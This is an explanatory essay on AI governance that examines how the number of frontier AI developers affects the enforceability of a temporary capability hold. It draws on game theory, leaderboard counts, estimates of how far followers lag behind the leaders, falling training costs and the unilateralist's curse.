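# Why the number of frontier AI developers affects whether a capability hold can be enforced

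## What is a capability hold, and why might the number of developers matter?

A capability hold is a temporary limit on how capable newly trained artificial intelligence (AI) models may be. Developers agree to the limit, or a government imposes it, so that safety work can catch up. During the hold, companies can still run their existing models and train new ones below the limit. The time gained goes mainly to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. AI systems at the permitted level would do much of that research.

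Several companies, in more than one country, can train models close to the frontier, meaning the capability of the best models at a given time. If one company goes past the ceiling while the rest wait, the others lose ground and the danger the hold was meant to postpone arrives anyway. Writers on AI governance commonly assume that this becomes much harder to prevent as the number of developers rises. The assumption is plausible, but it combines several mechanisms that may behave quite differently.

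### What the time is for

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a simple model that places AI systems on a single scale of capability. A developer's "capability frontier" is the most powerful system it has built or deployed. Its "safety range" extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The developer's task is to keep its frontier within its safety range. Safety progress widens the range, risk evaluation locates its limit, and capability restraint is the ability to stop before crossing that limit and wait for safety progress to extend it.

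A hold is capability restraint by several developers at once. Carlsmith's two positions are specific to each developer. This complicates any common ceiling, because the same level may lie well within a careful developer's range and outside a careless one's.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the model to argue that much safety research depends on restraint. (They define AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as proficient as the best humans in every cognitive domain.) If evaluators find that the next model would be unsafe and nobody can stop its release, the finding is of little use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that if racing doubled the speed of development, safety researchers would have half as long to study systems at any given level before stronger ones replaced them. A hold would instead give researchers more time with systems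 at one level. The main objection is that alignment research also needs stronger systems to study, so slowing the frontier slows the research too. Results from systems below the ceiling may not carry over to systems above it.

The height of the ceiling therefore matters as well as how long it lasts. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), argues that human alignment researchers are too few and too slow to do the work alone if the problem is hard. A hold that relies on AIs to do alignment research has to leave developers with models good enough to do it and enough computing power to run many of them.

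### Holds, pacing and halts

Under a full halt, developers stop all frontier training. Carlsmith uses "red-lighting" for stopping dangerous development and "green-lighting" for approving the next step once it is suitably safe. A full halt uses only red-lighting. He accepts that this may be the simplest rule to agree on, but he doubts anyone could sustain it for decades.

Pacing means slowing the growth of capability without fixing a ceiling. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but wants the industry to slow down enough to steer safely. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 comes closer to a hold, with a ceiling that can move. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive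 and president, want limits on how far AI may exceed people. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grows, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Carlsmith also prefers restraint that applies again at each new level over a single long pause after which the race resumes.

The distinction between these arrangements matters for enforcement because each is violated in a different way. Under a halt, any frontier training run is a violation, so an inspector only has to find it. Under a hold, the run may be legitimate, and whether it breaks the rule depends on the capabilities of the model it produces. Under pacing, an outsider needs to know when work started and how long the developer waited.

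A single developer can also restrain itself without any agreement. Carlsmith calls one form of this "burning a lead", in which a company that is ahead uses its lead to do safety work. The time it gains is limited to the size of its lead. If it waits longer, it falls behind, and the companies still racing create the same risk without it.

### Enforcement and its costs

Enforcement here means everything that makes developers respect an announced ceiling, which includes setting the ceiling, monitoring each developer, judging whether anyone has breached it, and responding. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a detailed scheme of this type. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails pauses certain research and development. Once notified, the other developers pause related work, and everyone resumes only after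 meeting safety thresholds. The paper's four variants differ mostly in who judges and who responds. One relies on public pressure, another on an agreement among developers, a third on a single auditor serving them all, and the last on law.

The ceiling has to be defined by something people can measure. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other tests. Inspectors could more easily check a limit on computing power, because large data centres and specialised chips are hard to hide. But as algorithms improve, the same computing power yields a more capable model, so Carlsmith expects that such limits would have to tighten over time.

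Observation is weak when all the evidence comes from the developer. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter commentary, complains that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training begins. The commentator still believes that Anthropic moved something, because its share prospectus also reported a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

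Even good evidence needs interpretation. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), Altman and Brockman acknowledge that applying their criteria will take some judgement. Whoever judges can miss a real breach or raise a false alarm by finding that a developer broke the hold when it did not.

The response to a breach has to make breaking the agreement unattractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reserve the word "enforcement" for this step, because it alone changes what a party gains by breaking an agreement. They mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point but admit that there are few concrete proposals. Carlsmith thinks hostile states may need the threat of cyber or physical attacks on data centres as a backstop, at the risk of war.

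Monitoring and verification are two of the three kinds of cost that a hold involves. *Monitoring* is collecting information about what a developer is training and running. *Verification* is judging from that information, to a standard the other parties accept, whether the developer is complying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use "verification" for both, but monitoring can succeed where verification fails. For example, a satellite photograph of a data centre is a cheap way to monitor it, but the photograph may not settle whether the developer is complying if rivals disagree about what the building is for.

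*Trust cost* is what parties spend or give up to be confident that the others will comply where they cannot check. Carlsmith describes a case where it could be large. Suppose the United States wants an international body's permission to build its next model, and the safety case contains its most valuable technical secrets. Some of the body's staff may be working for China. If the United States discloses the secrets, it may lose part of its lead, and the leak may speed up illicit projects elsewhere. If it withholds them, everyone else has to trust its claim that the model is safe. The problem is milder within one country, because competing companies can show their secrets to a regulator that is not competing with them.

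### Who counts as an independent developer

An independent developer is an organisation that can train a model near the frontier and decides for itself whether to do so. A firm that only adapts another company's model does not count, however popular its product, because it cannot train a model that exceeds the ceiling. Two laboratories count as one developer if a single board decides for both. A company subject to a national regulator still counts, because its managers can choose to break the law and risk the penalties.

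The number of parties also depends on who signs the agreement. A treaty between two governments has two parties, even if a dozen developers work under them, and each government is then responsible for companies it does not run. Developers are independent in this sense if each makes its own decisions, though the same market boom or frightening accident can still push them all in one direction.

### Why a developer might break a hold

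In a prisoner's dilemma, each party's self-interest defeats an agreement that would benefit both. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a version for two parties in an AI race, which also applies to two developers under a hold. Higher numbers are better.

| | Developer B keeps the hold | Developer B breaks the hold |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer A keeps the hold** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
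| **Developer A breaks the hold** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps the hold, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by breaking it. If B breaks the hold, A gets 0 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it. A does better by breaking the hold in either case, and so does B. Both therefore break it and get 2, although both would have gotten 3 by keeping it. This outcome is the game's only equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone.

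AI companies said in 2026 that they would slow down if others verifiably did. Verification is the most important part of that condition. If each of two developers could see the other's choice and respond at once, neither could get the payoff of 4 for continuing while the other slowed down. They would then be choosing between 3 each if both slowed down and 2 each if both continued.

In practice, developers respond to a breach only after a delay, but they face the same choice again with every new model, and this repetition can partly substitute for an enforcer. Suppose each developer keeps the hold as long as the other has always kept it, and abandons it for good after any breach. A developer that cheats gains 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later period (2 instead of 3). Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures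 how much a developer values a gain one period later relative to the same gain now. The later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which equals the gain of 1 when *d* is one half. If *d* is greater than one half, a developer will keep the hold even with nobody to compel it.

Slow detection weakens this. If the other side needs *k* periods to discover a breach and react, the cheat collects the extra 1 in each of them, and the condition becomes *d*ᵏ ≥ ½. This means *d* must be at least about 0.71 for two periods and about 0.84 for four. The calculation uses the payoffs as amounts, whereas Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intended only their order to matter, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates.

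Repetition can deter cheating only if there are later rounds in which to punish it, and there would be none if one breach gave the cheating developer a permanent and decisive lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a lead is easy to get, partly because rivals could steal or imitate the winning model. If a hold has a fixed end date, neither developer has future cooperation to protect on the last day, so both cheat. Knowing this, both have reason to cheat the day before, and so on back to the start. A ceiling that rises when developers meet a safety standard avoids the fixed date. False alarms remain a problem under either design, because a mistaken accusation triggers the same retaliation as a real breach.

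Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that the prisoner's dilemma is the right game, and give the table above as the view they oppose. They argue that a race is worse for everyone than its advocates admit and that cooperation brings its own benefits. Their final version gives each party 5 if both refrain from racing and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other party gets 0. Each party then does best by making the same choice as the other. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. It has two equilibria, one where both refrain and one where both race, and which one results depends on what each party expects the other to do.

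Carlsmith reaches the same structure from probabilities. He imagines two countries, with a 50% chance of human extinction if yours rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If extinction counts as 0 and a future led by your own country counts as 1, then against a rival that waits, rushing is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared future. Waiting is therefore better if you value the shared future at more than about 0.56. For a government that puts the risk at 2% if it rushes and 1% if nobody does, waiting is better only if it values a shared future at about 0.99 or more. Two governments with the same ambitions can thus be playing different games because they disagree about the danger. Carlsmith concedes that an actor who does not believe in the risk may rush whatever the others do, and may not even want a regime in which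 everyone slows down.

### Three claims about numbers

Carlsmith writes in his 2025 essay that many of these dynamics get worse as the number of actors increases, but he does not elaborate. His remark combines at least three claims.

The number of developers might affect a capability hold in three ways. First, each added developer is another organisation that might break the hold out of ambition, by mistake, or because it thinks the danger is imaginary. This could raise the chance of a breach even if each developer were as reliable as before. Second, each developer may be more tempted to cheat when it has more rivals. This claim is about payoffs, and game theorists have formal results on it. Third, monitoring, verification and building trust may cost more. Higher costs don't necessarily make a breach more likely, since a hold among twenty reliable developers might be expensive to monitor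 and still be safe.

People who say that the difficulty "grows sharply" could also mean very different rates of growth. Growth is linear if each added developer adds the same amount of difficulty, as when an inspectorate hires one team per developer. It is quadratic if the difficulty depends on the number of pairs, as when every developer insists on inspecting every other. Two developers make one pair, five make ten and twenty make 190. Growth is exponential if each added developer multiplies the total difficulty by a fixed factor.

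Over the range that matters, a cost that grows exponentially can rise less than a linear or pairwise one. Between two developers and twenty, a linear cost with no fixed part rises tenfold and a pairwise cost rises 190-fold. A cost that compounds at 10% per added developer rises only about 5.6-fold, while one that compounds at 30% rises about 112-fold.

The chance of a breach, the cost of monitoring and the temptation to cheat also need not grow in the same way as the number of developers rises. The chance of a breach has to level off, however steeply it climbs at first, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Monitoring costs have no such limit. Temptation might hardly change between five developers and twenty if a developer with four rivals already assumes that one of them is cheating.

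## How many developers would a hold have to include, and for how long?

The frontier in late 2026 had one, three, five or more than a dozen developers, depending on how it is defined. The right definition depends on how long the hold has to last. A company two years behind the leaders is no threat to a six-month hold, but it could undo a three-year one.

### Counting the companies near the top

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine tests, mostly text-based and in English. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of the score. The table groups companies by their best model on version 5.0 of the index, using scores from the company's *LLM Leaderboard* for 30 October 2026. The running totals are a tally of those scores.

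| Points behind the leader | Companies in this band (score) | Total so far | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Google (59) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | Anthropic (58), OpenAI (57) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 to 10 | Meta (50) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 11 to 15 | Moonshot AI (46) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 16 to 25 | xAI (35), Alibaba (34) | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 26 to 30 | DeepSeek (32), Z.ai (32), Xiaomi (30), Ant Group (29), MiniMax (29), StepFun (29) | 13 | 5 | 8 |

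The first company from outside the United States and China is Mistral, in France, with 26. A treaty between the American and Chinese governments would therefore cover all thirteen companies in the table, while an agreement among American companies would cover five.

Moving the cut-off changes the number of companies in some ranges but not in others, because the scores cluster. Any cut-off between 2 and 8 points includes three companies, and any between 13 and 23 points includes five. Above 23 points the count rises quickly, because many Chinese companies score within a few points of each other.

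These counts go out of date quickly. On 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of its index, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google's best model was 8 points behind the leader. Three days later, a new model put Google first and raised the number of companies within 5 points of the top from two to three. In mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If that score is on the same version of the index, Anthropic was briefly the only company within 5 points of the top. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released new flagships within the next nine days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

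A change in the tests can alter the number of developers counted at the frontier as much as a change in the models. On 1 September, under an older version of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66 and xAI's Grok 4.6 a score of 61, so xAI looked like a close rival. Under version 5.0, Fable 5.1 scores 50 and xAI's newer Grok 4.7 scores 35. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) warns that scores from different versions may differ because the tests changed as well as the models. A hold that defined its membership by an index score would also need to specify the index version, or a routine update could add or drop members.

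Other measures put different developers at the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* tests models on work tasks from 44 occupations and compares their results in pairs. It uses Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. In late November, Anthropic (1866), Meta (1857) and Moonshot (1856) were tied within the margin of error, with Alibaba close behind at 1809. DeepSeek (1746) was slightly ahead of Google (1733), which had led the Intelligence Index a month earlier.

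Chinese models rank well below the leaders on Arena, a site where users vote blind between two models' answers, but the gap in ratings is small. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic filled the overall top ten for the week of 16 to 22 November. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, ranked 22nd but was only 39 points behind the leader, which means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, cautions that the votes reflect users' preferences and do not measure absolute ability.

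None of these rankings directly measures the abilities a hold would most likely be meant to limit, such as hacking or doing AI research without human help. A company could rank twentieth in Arena's voting and much higher at finding software vulnerabilities.

### How far behind the others are

For planning a hold, it is more useful to measure the gap between developers in time than in points. A developer's lag is the time it needs to reach a capability level that the leader has already reached. Most published estimates of lag compare closed models, which companies run on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download.

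Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of capability from the research institute Epoch AI. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had put the lag at three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change as a slight widening.

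The lag appears to be longer in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported on 16 October that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The four-month figure is approximate. Epoch AI reports that the frontier on its general index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points corresponds to almost seven months of progress. Both numbers can be right, because the frontier moves in jumps and a lag measured from release dates can differ from one calculated from the trend. A planner would do better to use a range of four to seven months.

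The four-month average may overstate the lag of the nearest company outside a hold, because it measures open-weight models and the companies left out need not publish their weights. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released in November, is closed, and so is Meta's strongest model on the October table. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46, counts as an open-weight model on the index, but Moonshot had not released its weights when Artificial Analysis announced version 5. The best open-weight models that people could download at that point scored 32.

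Release dates also don't show unfinished work. Google gained 9 points between 27 and 30 October because it already had a much better model in preparation while its public score suggested that it was behind. An outsider might likewise be weeks from the ceiling when its latest public model is months from it. Public rankings can understate how far ahead the leaders' restricted models are. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, only to organisations that pass its verification, and OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers.

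### How long a partial hold lasts

Suppose the members of a hold stop at the capability of their best models, and the nearest company outside the hold is *g* points behind and gaining *s* points a year. It catches up after *g*/*s* years. If it advances as fast as the leaders did before the hold, that time equals the number of years it was behind them when the hold began.

If every closed-model developer joined a hold on 1 January 2027 and open-weight developers were left out, a four-month lag would mean that an open-weight model matched the ceiling around the beginning of May. For a ceiling on cyber capabilities, the six-to-seven-month lag would put the date in July. An 8-point gap and progress of 14 points a year would put it in late July. After that, the outsiders could pass the ceiling, and the members would have to persuade them to stop, accept being overtaken, or resume their own training.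 Carlsmith's idea of burning a lead, which he applies to a single company, also applies to a group, whose lead is its distance from the nearest non-member.

Raising the ceiling does not give the members more time at it before an outsider catches up. If the ceiling is 7 points above today's best models and progress is 14 points a year, the members reach it in six months and an outsider four months behind reaches it in ten, so the members still wait for only four months. The higher ceiling may be better for safety research, since the models are stronger during those four months, but it also makes whatever the outsider builds next more dangerous.

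Adding a developer lengthens a hold only if that developer was the nearest one outside it. In the October table, Meta is the nearest developer outside a hold by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta's best model scored 50, the same as Claude Fable 5.1 in one of its settings, and Fable 5.1 was available by 1 September. By that measure, Meta was about two months behind. Adding xAI but not Meta would not lengthen the hold. If Meta joined, Moonshot would set the limit, and its score of 46 was still below Anthropic's score two months earlier.

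Adding Moonshot would have had the largest effect, because the next company, xAI, was another 11 points behind. The five members, in two countries, would then have had a long time before anyone else caught up. But that gap may already have closed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*, Alibaba has replaced the model that scored 34 with Qwen4 Max, which came within 60 points of the leader on GDPval-AA in November.

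The number of outsiders also matters when nobody knows their lags precisely. Suppose each outsider's lag is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 12 months, independently of the others. With *n* outsiders, the first one reaches the ceiling after 4 + 8/(*n* + 1) months on average, which is 8 months with one outsider, about 6.7 with two, 5.3 with five and 4.4 with twenty. These lags are invented, but the pattern holds more widely. Many outsiders that seem far behind can limit a hold as much as one that is close behind, because only one of them has to be further along than expected.

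Whether members would want to stay in such a hold while outsiders gain on them depends on their incentives, which game theorists have studied for other kinds of agreement.

### Would outsiders slow down too?

The examples so far assume that outsiders keep their old pace once the leaders stop, but they might slow down. An outsider can train its model on a stronger model's answers (distillation), read the leaders' papers, hire their staff, and avoid approaches that the leaders have tried and dropped. If most of its progress comes from these sources, it will slow down when they run out.

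Under a hold, members go on selling the models they already have, so an outsider can keep learning from them until it reaches the ceiling. Past that point it has no stronger model to copy and must make progress on its own. This would help the hold considerably, since the damage comes from an outsider passing the ceiling. If an outsider's pace halved from 14 to 7 points a year, it would need nearly fourteen months instead of seven to close an 8-point gap, and it might then stay near the ceiling for some time.

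We cannot tell from the evidence how large this effect would be. Open-weight models have stayed three to four months behind the frontier for about a year, even as the frontier kept advancing. That steady gap could mean that their developers are copying the leaders or that they are doing independent research at the same speed. The two explanations predict different outcomes only when the leaders stop, which has not happened.

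Meta and Moonshot match Anthropic on GDPval-AA's work tasks, which is some evidence that followers don't depend heavily on the leader. To catch up on those tasks, a company must have its own methods or be very good at copying. A hold could also free up resources for outsiders if members stop training larger models and then buy fewer chips or lay off researchers. It would free up less if it directed members' computing power to alignment research.

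Cyber models may offer a partial test of whether withholding strong models slows followers. The leaders restricted access to GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos 5.2 in November, after Epoch measured the six-to-seven-month lag. If the restrictions slow followers, that lag should grow over the following year. A wider lag would be weak evidence, though, because the leaders might have pulled ahead for other reasons.

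### Why the count grows during a hold

Reaching a fixed level of capability gets cheaper every year, because algorithms and training methods improve to need less computing power for the same result, and chips improve too. This is easy to miss while the frontier keeps moving, because the newest models get more expensive. A hold fixes the level, so each year more organisations can afford to reach it.

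The best-known estimate of the algorithmic part comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was five to fourteen months, equivalent to a yearly fall of about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

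The table takes a training run that costs $1 billion when the hold begins and shows its cost falling by a factor of 3, 6 or 16 each year. A factor of 3 is close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate. Factors of 6 and 16 are above their interval and halve the cost about every four and a half months and every three months, respectively. The last column uses an invented assumption that five organisations can pay for the run at the start and that this number doubles whenever the cost falls fourfold.

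| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Organisations able to pay after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $333 million | $111 million | 15 |
| 6 times | $167 million | $28 million | 30 |
| 16 times | $63 million | $4 million | 80 |

Even within Ho and colleagues' interval, the cost of reaching the ceiling after two years could be from about $36 million to $305 million. At the slowest rate, a two-year hold would have to add a few members, while at the fastest, a single university department might be able to reach the ceiling.

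The true figure could be above 3. Ho and colleagues studied how well models predict text, and their data end in 2023, before developers began to gain a lot from training models to reason through problems. They also counted only computing power, so cheaper chips would reduce the cost further. An organisation repeating others' work can also skip the failed experiments. But some of the gains came from the companies that would be holding, so the cost might fall more slowly if they moved their researchers to alignment and stopped publishing efficiency improvements.

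Prices for using models also fall quickly, but they are a poor guide to training costs. On the October table, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49 at $12.99 per task in its most expensive setting, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra scored 51 at $0.96. This thirteenfold difference in cost per task reflects each company's pricing and how long its model spends on a task, as well as how efficient the model is.

Arena ratings roughly show the same growth in the number of developers without a hold. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481) at the top in March, with Alibaba and DeepSeek some way behind. By late November, Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai also had models rated 1,481 or higher, so the number of companies at that level had doubled from four to eight in about eight months. Elo ratings are relative and the scale may have drifted,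 so the doubling is only suggestive. Those companies were also spending more each year, which a hold would not necessarily prevent.

Carlsmith expects limits on computing power to tighten over time, and they would have to fall as fast as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a limit that covered $1 billion training runs in the first year would have to cover $111 million runs two years later. Inspectors would then have to watch every organisation able to spend $111 million, and many of those would never have appeared in a table of frontier developers.

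### Could one or two leaders be enough?

Some observers think the many developers behind the leaders hardly matter. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, argued in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. He added that China is too far behind for an American slowdown to endanger the West's lead. If he is right, a hold needs to include only those two companies, which would make it easier to manage than one with more members.

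The strongest support for this view is financial. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what Anthropic and OpenAI earn from AI. A company spending $40 billion a year could pay for a $1 billion training run with nine days' spending, so the leaders can attempt projects that no smaller developer can afford.

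But a hold removes this advantage, because the leader has agreed not to use its spending to advance the frontier. The outsider only has to reach a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper every year. Large clusters would matter again if the danger came from models far above the ceiling, since those would still need enormous computing power. In that case, a hold among the few owners of the largest clusters could prevent the worst outcomes even if smaller developers gradually passed the ceiling.

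Google's jump in October is harder to reconcile with Alberto's view. When he wrote, a hold between Anthropic and OpenAI would have left out Google, which led the Intelligence Index within two months. A rival that close could undermine even a short pause. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in November is much shorter than the four-month lag of open-weight models, so Z.ai and DeepSeek hardly threaten it, but OpenAI and Google do. A hold of two or three months could reasonably leave out everyone below Meta, but a year-long hold could not, whichever measured lag is used.

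The supply of chips is also growing fast enough to weaken the leaders' control of large clusters. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google. Epoch AI estimates that they had the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips, double the previous quarter's total. Even if most new chips go to the largest buyers, an outsider needs a shrinking share of the world's chips to reach a fixed capability ceiling, because the total stock is growing and better algorithms reduce the size of the cluster required.

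## How fast does the chance of a breach grow with the number of developers?

A short hold may need only two or three members, while one that lasts for years may need twenty. To estimate how much the extra members weaken the hold, suppose that each developer independently has the same probability *p* of complying for its full length. All *n* developers then comply with probability *p*ⁿ, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − *p*ⁿ.

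| Chance that each developer complies | Two all comply | Five all comply | Twenty all comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 82% |

AI developers have no track record from which to measure *p*, so 95% and 99% are only illustrations. A breach here can be deliberate cheating or an accident, such as a training run that produces a stronger model than planned. The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of developers in the same way.

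For a 90% chance of no breach, each developer's reliability, *p*, must equal the *n*th root of 0.9, which is 94.9% for two developers, 97.9% for five and 99.5% for twenty. With twenty developers, each can therefore have only about a tenth of the breach risk that each could have with two.

The length of the hold matters as much as the number of developers. If *p* is the chance that one developer complies for one year, the chance that *n* developers all comply for *t* years is *p* to the power *n* × *t*. A breach is therefore as likely with five developers over four years as with twenty over one year. If each developer breaches the hold once in twenty years on average, the expected wait for the first breach is ten years with two developers, four years with five and one year with twenty.

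### Breaches in good faith

A developer might also break a hold because it believes doing so is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study groups in which any member can take an action that affects all of them, such as releasing sulphate particles to cool the planet. If nineteen of twenty countries think this would do harm and one thinks it would do good, that one country releases the particles. The most optimistic member in effect decides for the group, even if every member wants the best for all. Bostrom et al. call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

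In their model, an action has a true value *V*, which is negative if the action does harm. Each agent estimates this value with a random error and acts if its estimate is above zero. *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. An agent refrains from a harmful action if its error is no larger than −*V*, so all *N* agents refrain with probability *F*(−*V*)ᴺ. This is the compounding formula again, with *F*(−*V*) as each agent's chance of complying.

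Bostrom and colleagues assume that each agent's error in estimating an action's value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each agent has a 16% chance of acting by mistake, and with four agents the chance that at least one does is about 50%. The table's percentages come from applying their formula to a hold, where the action is training a model above the ceiling. The harm in each row is in standard deviations of the error.

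| True value of passing the ceiling | Breach with two developers | Breach with five | Breach with twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 29% | 58% | 97% |
| −2 | 4.5% | 11% | 37% |
| −3 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

When the harm is large compared with the error, even twenty developers seldom make the mistake. Halving the error moves the group from the first row to the second. With twenty developers, this cuts the chance of a breach from 97% to 37%, nearly as much as removing eighteen of them would. Better evidence about the danger can therefore provide much of the reduction in risk that a smaller group would.

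Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas prove in an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013) that the chance of a mistaken action approaches certainty as the number of agents grows, unless the action is so harmful that no error could make it look good. They add that if agents lean towards optimism, even a single agent may be likely to act. AI developers may well lean that way because they profit from stronger models. Their interests may also differ from everyone else's, which the paper's mathematical model leaves out.

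The curse works in reverse when an action needs everyone's consent. Bostrom and colleagues mention treaties that every signatory must ratify, where the most pessimistic member can block a good decision. A hold whose ceiling can be raised could have this problem. If all twenty developers had to approve each increase, and an increase was worth +1 on the same scale, there would be a 97% chance that at least one wrongly refused. Frustrated members might then leave, so a unanimity rule could make the hold less stable.

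### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents lower their chance of acting alone by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this. The first is to share data and reasoning in the hope of resolving the disagreement. In AI, sharing could expose technical secrets, and people with the same facts often still disagree.

Each agent can also demand stronger evidence before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when harmful and beneficial actions are equally common, an agent should act only if its estimate of the action's value exceeds 0.54 in a group of two and 1 in a group of four. By the same formula, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that at least one of four agents takes an action worth −1 from about 50% to 9%.

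The third option is to let someone else decide, while each agent keeps its own opinion. The decision could follow existing law or a majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain genetic engineering experiments until they could discuss the risks together. The moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar the following February. A capability hold works similarly, because members no longer decide individually when to train the next model. National law only partly solves the problem, since the government most optimistic about an action is the most likely to allow it.

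*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a reply that draws on a 1998 result by the game theorists Feddersen and Pesendorfer, disputes that mistakes must become more likely as a group grows. An agent's choice matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others have probably seen signs of harm. One favourable sign is therefore weak evidence that acting is safe. Agents who reason this way act on a favourable sign only some of the time, and less often in larger groups.

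Suppose that an action is as likely to be good as bad, both kinds of mistake are equally serious, and each agent's impression is right 75% of the time. If the action is harmful and agents simply follow their impressions, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 44% in a group of two, 76% in a group of five and almost 100% in a group of twenty. With the reply's formula, the chances are 44%, 43% and 43%. Under other assumptions, the risk with the formula can rise or fall with the number of agents. A majority vote would do much better, with a risk of about 10% among five agents and 2% among fifteen. To use the formula, developers would also need to know how many others could act and expect them to reason in the same way.

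Some critics think the curse is a poor guide to policy. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites that admission in arguing against them. Bostrom and colleagues say that people may remember the successes better than the failures, or that the curse may once have offset too much deference to authority.

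In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but notes that institutions already restrain most unilateral action. Many cities could afford to cool the planet, yet he thinks it very unlikely that one would do so against the rest of the world's wishes. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories. The model's figures probably overstate the risk for a hold with strong legal backing, but they may fit a voluntary one quite well.

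### A hold as a weakest-link good

The economist Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, defines weakest-link goods as shared benefits where everyone gets only the smallest amount that any member contributes. A hold is similar, because the least restrained developer determines how far capability rises. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, make the same assumption in a model of two AI firms. The risk of disaster in their model depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of the current state of safety, however careful the other firm is.

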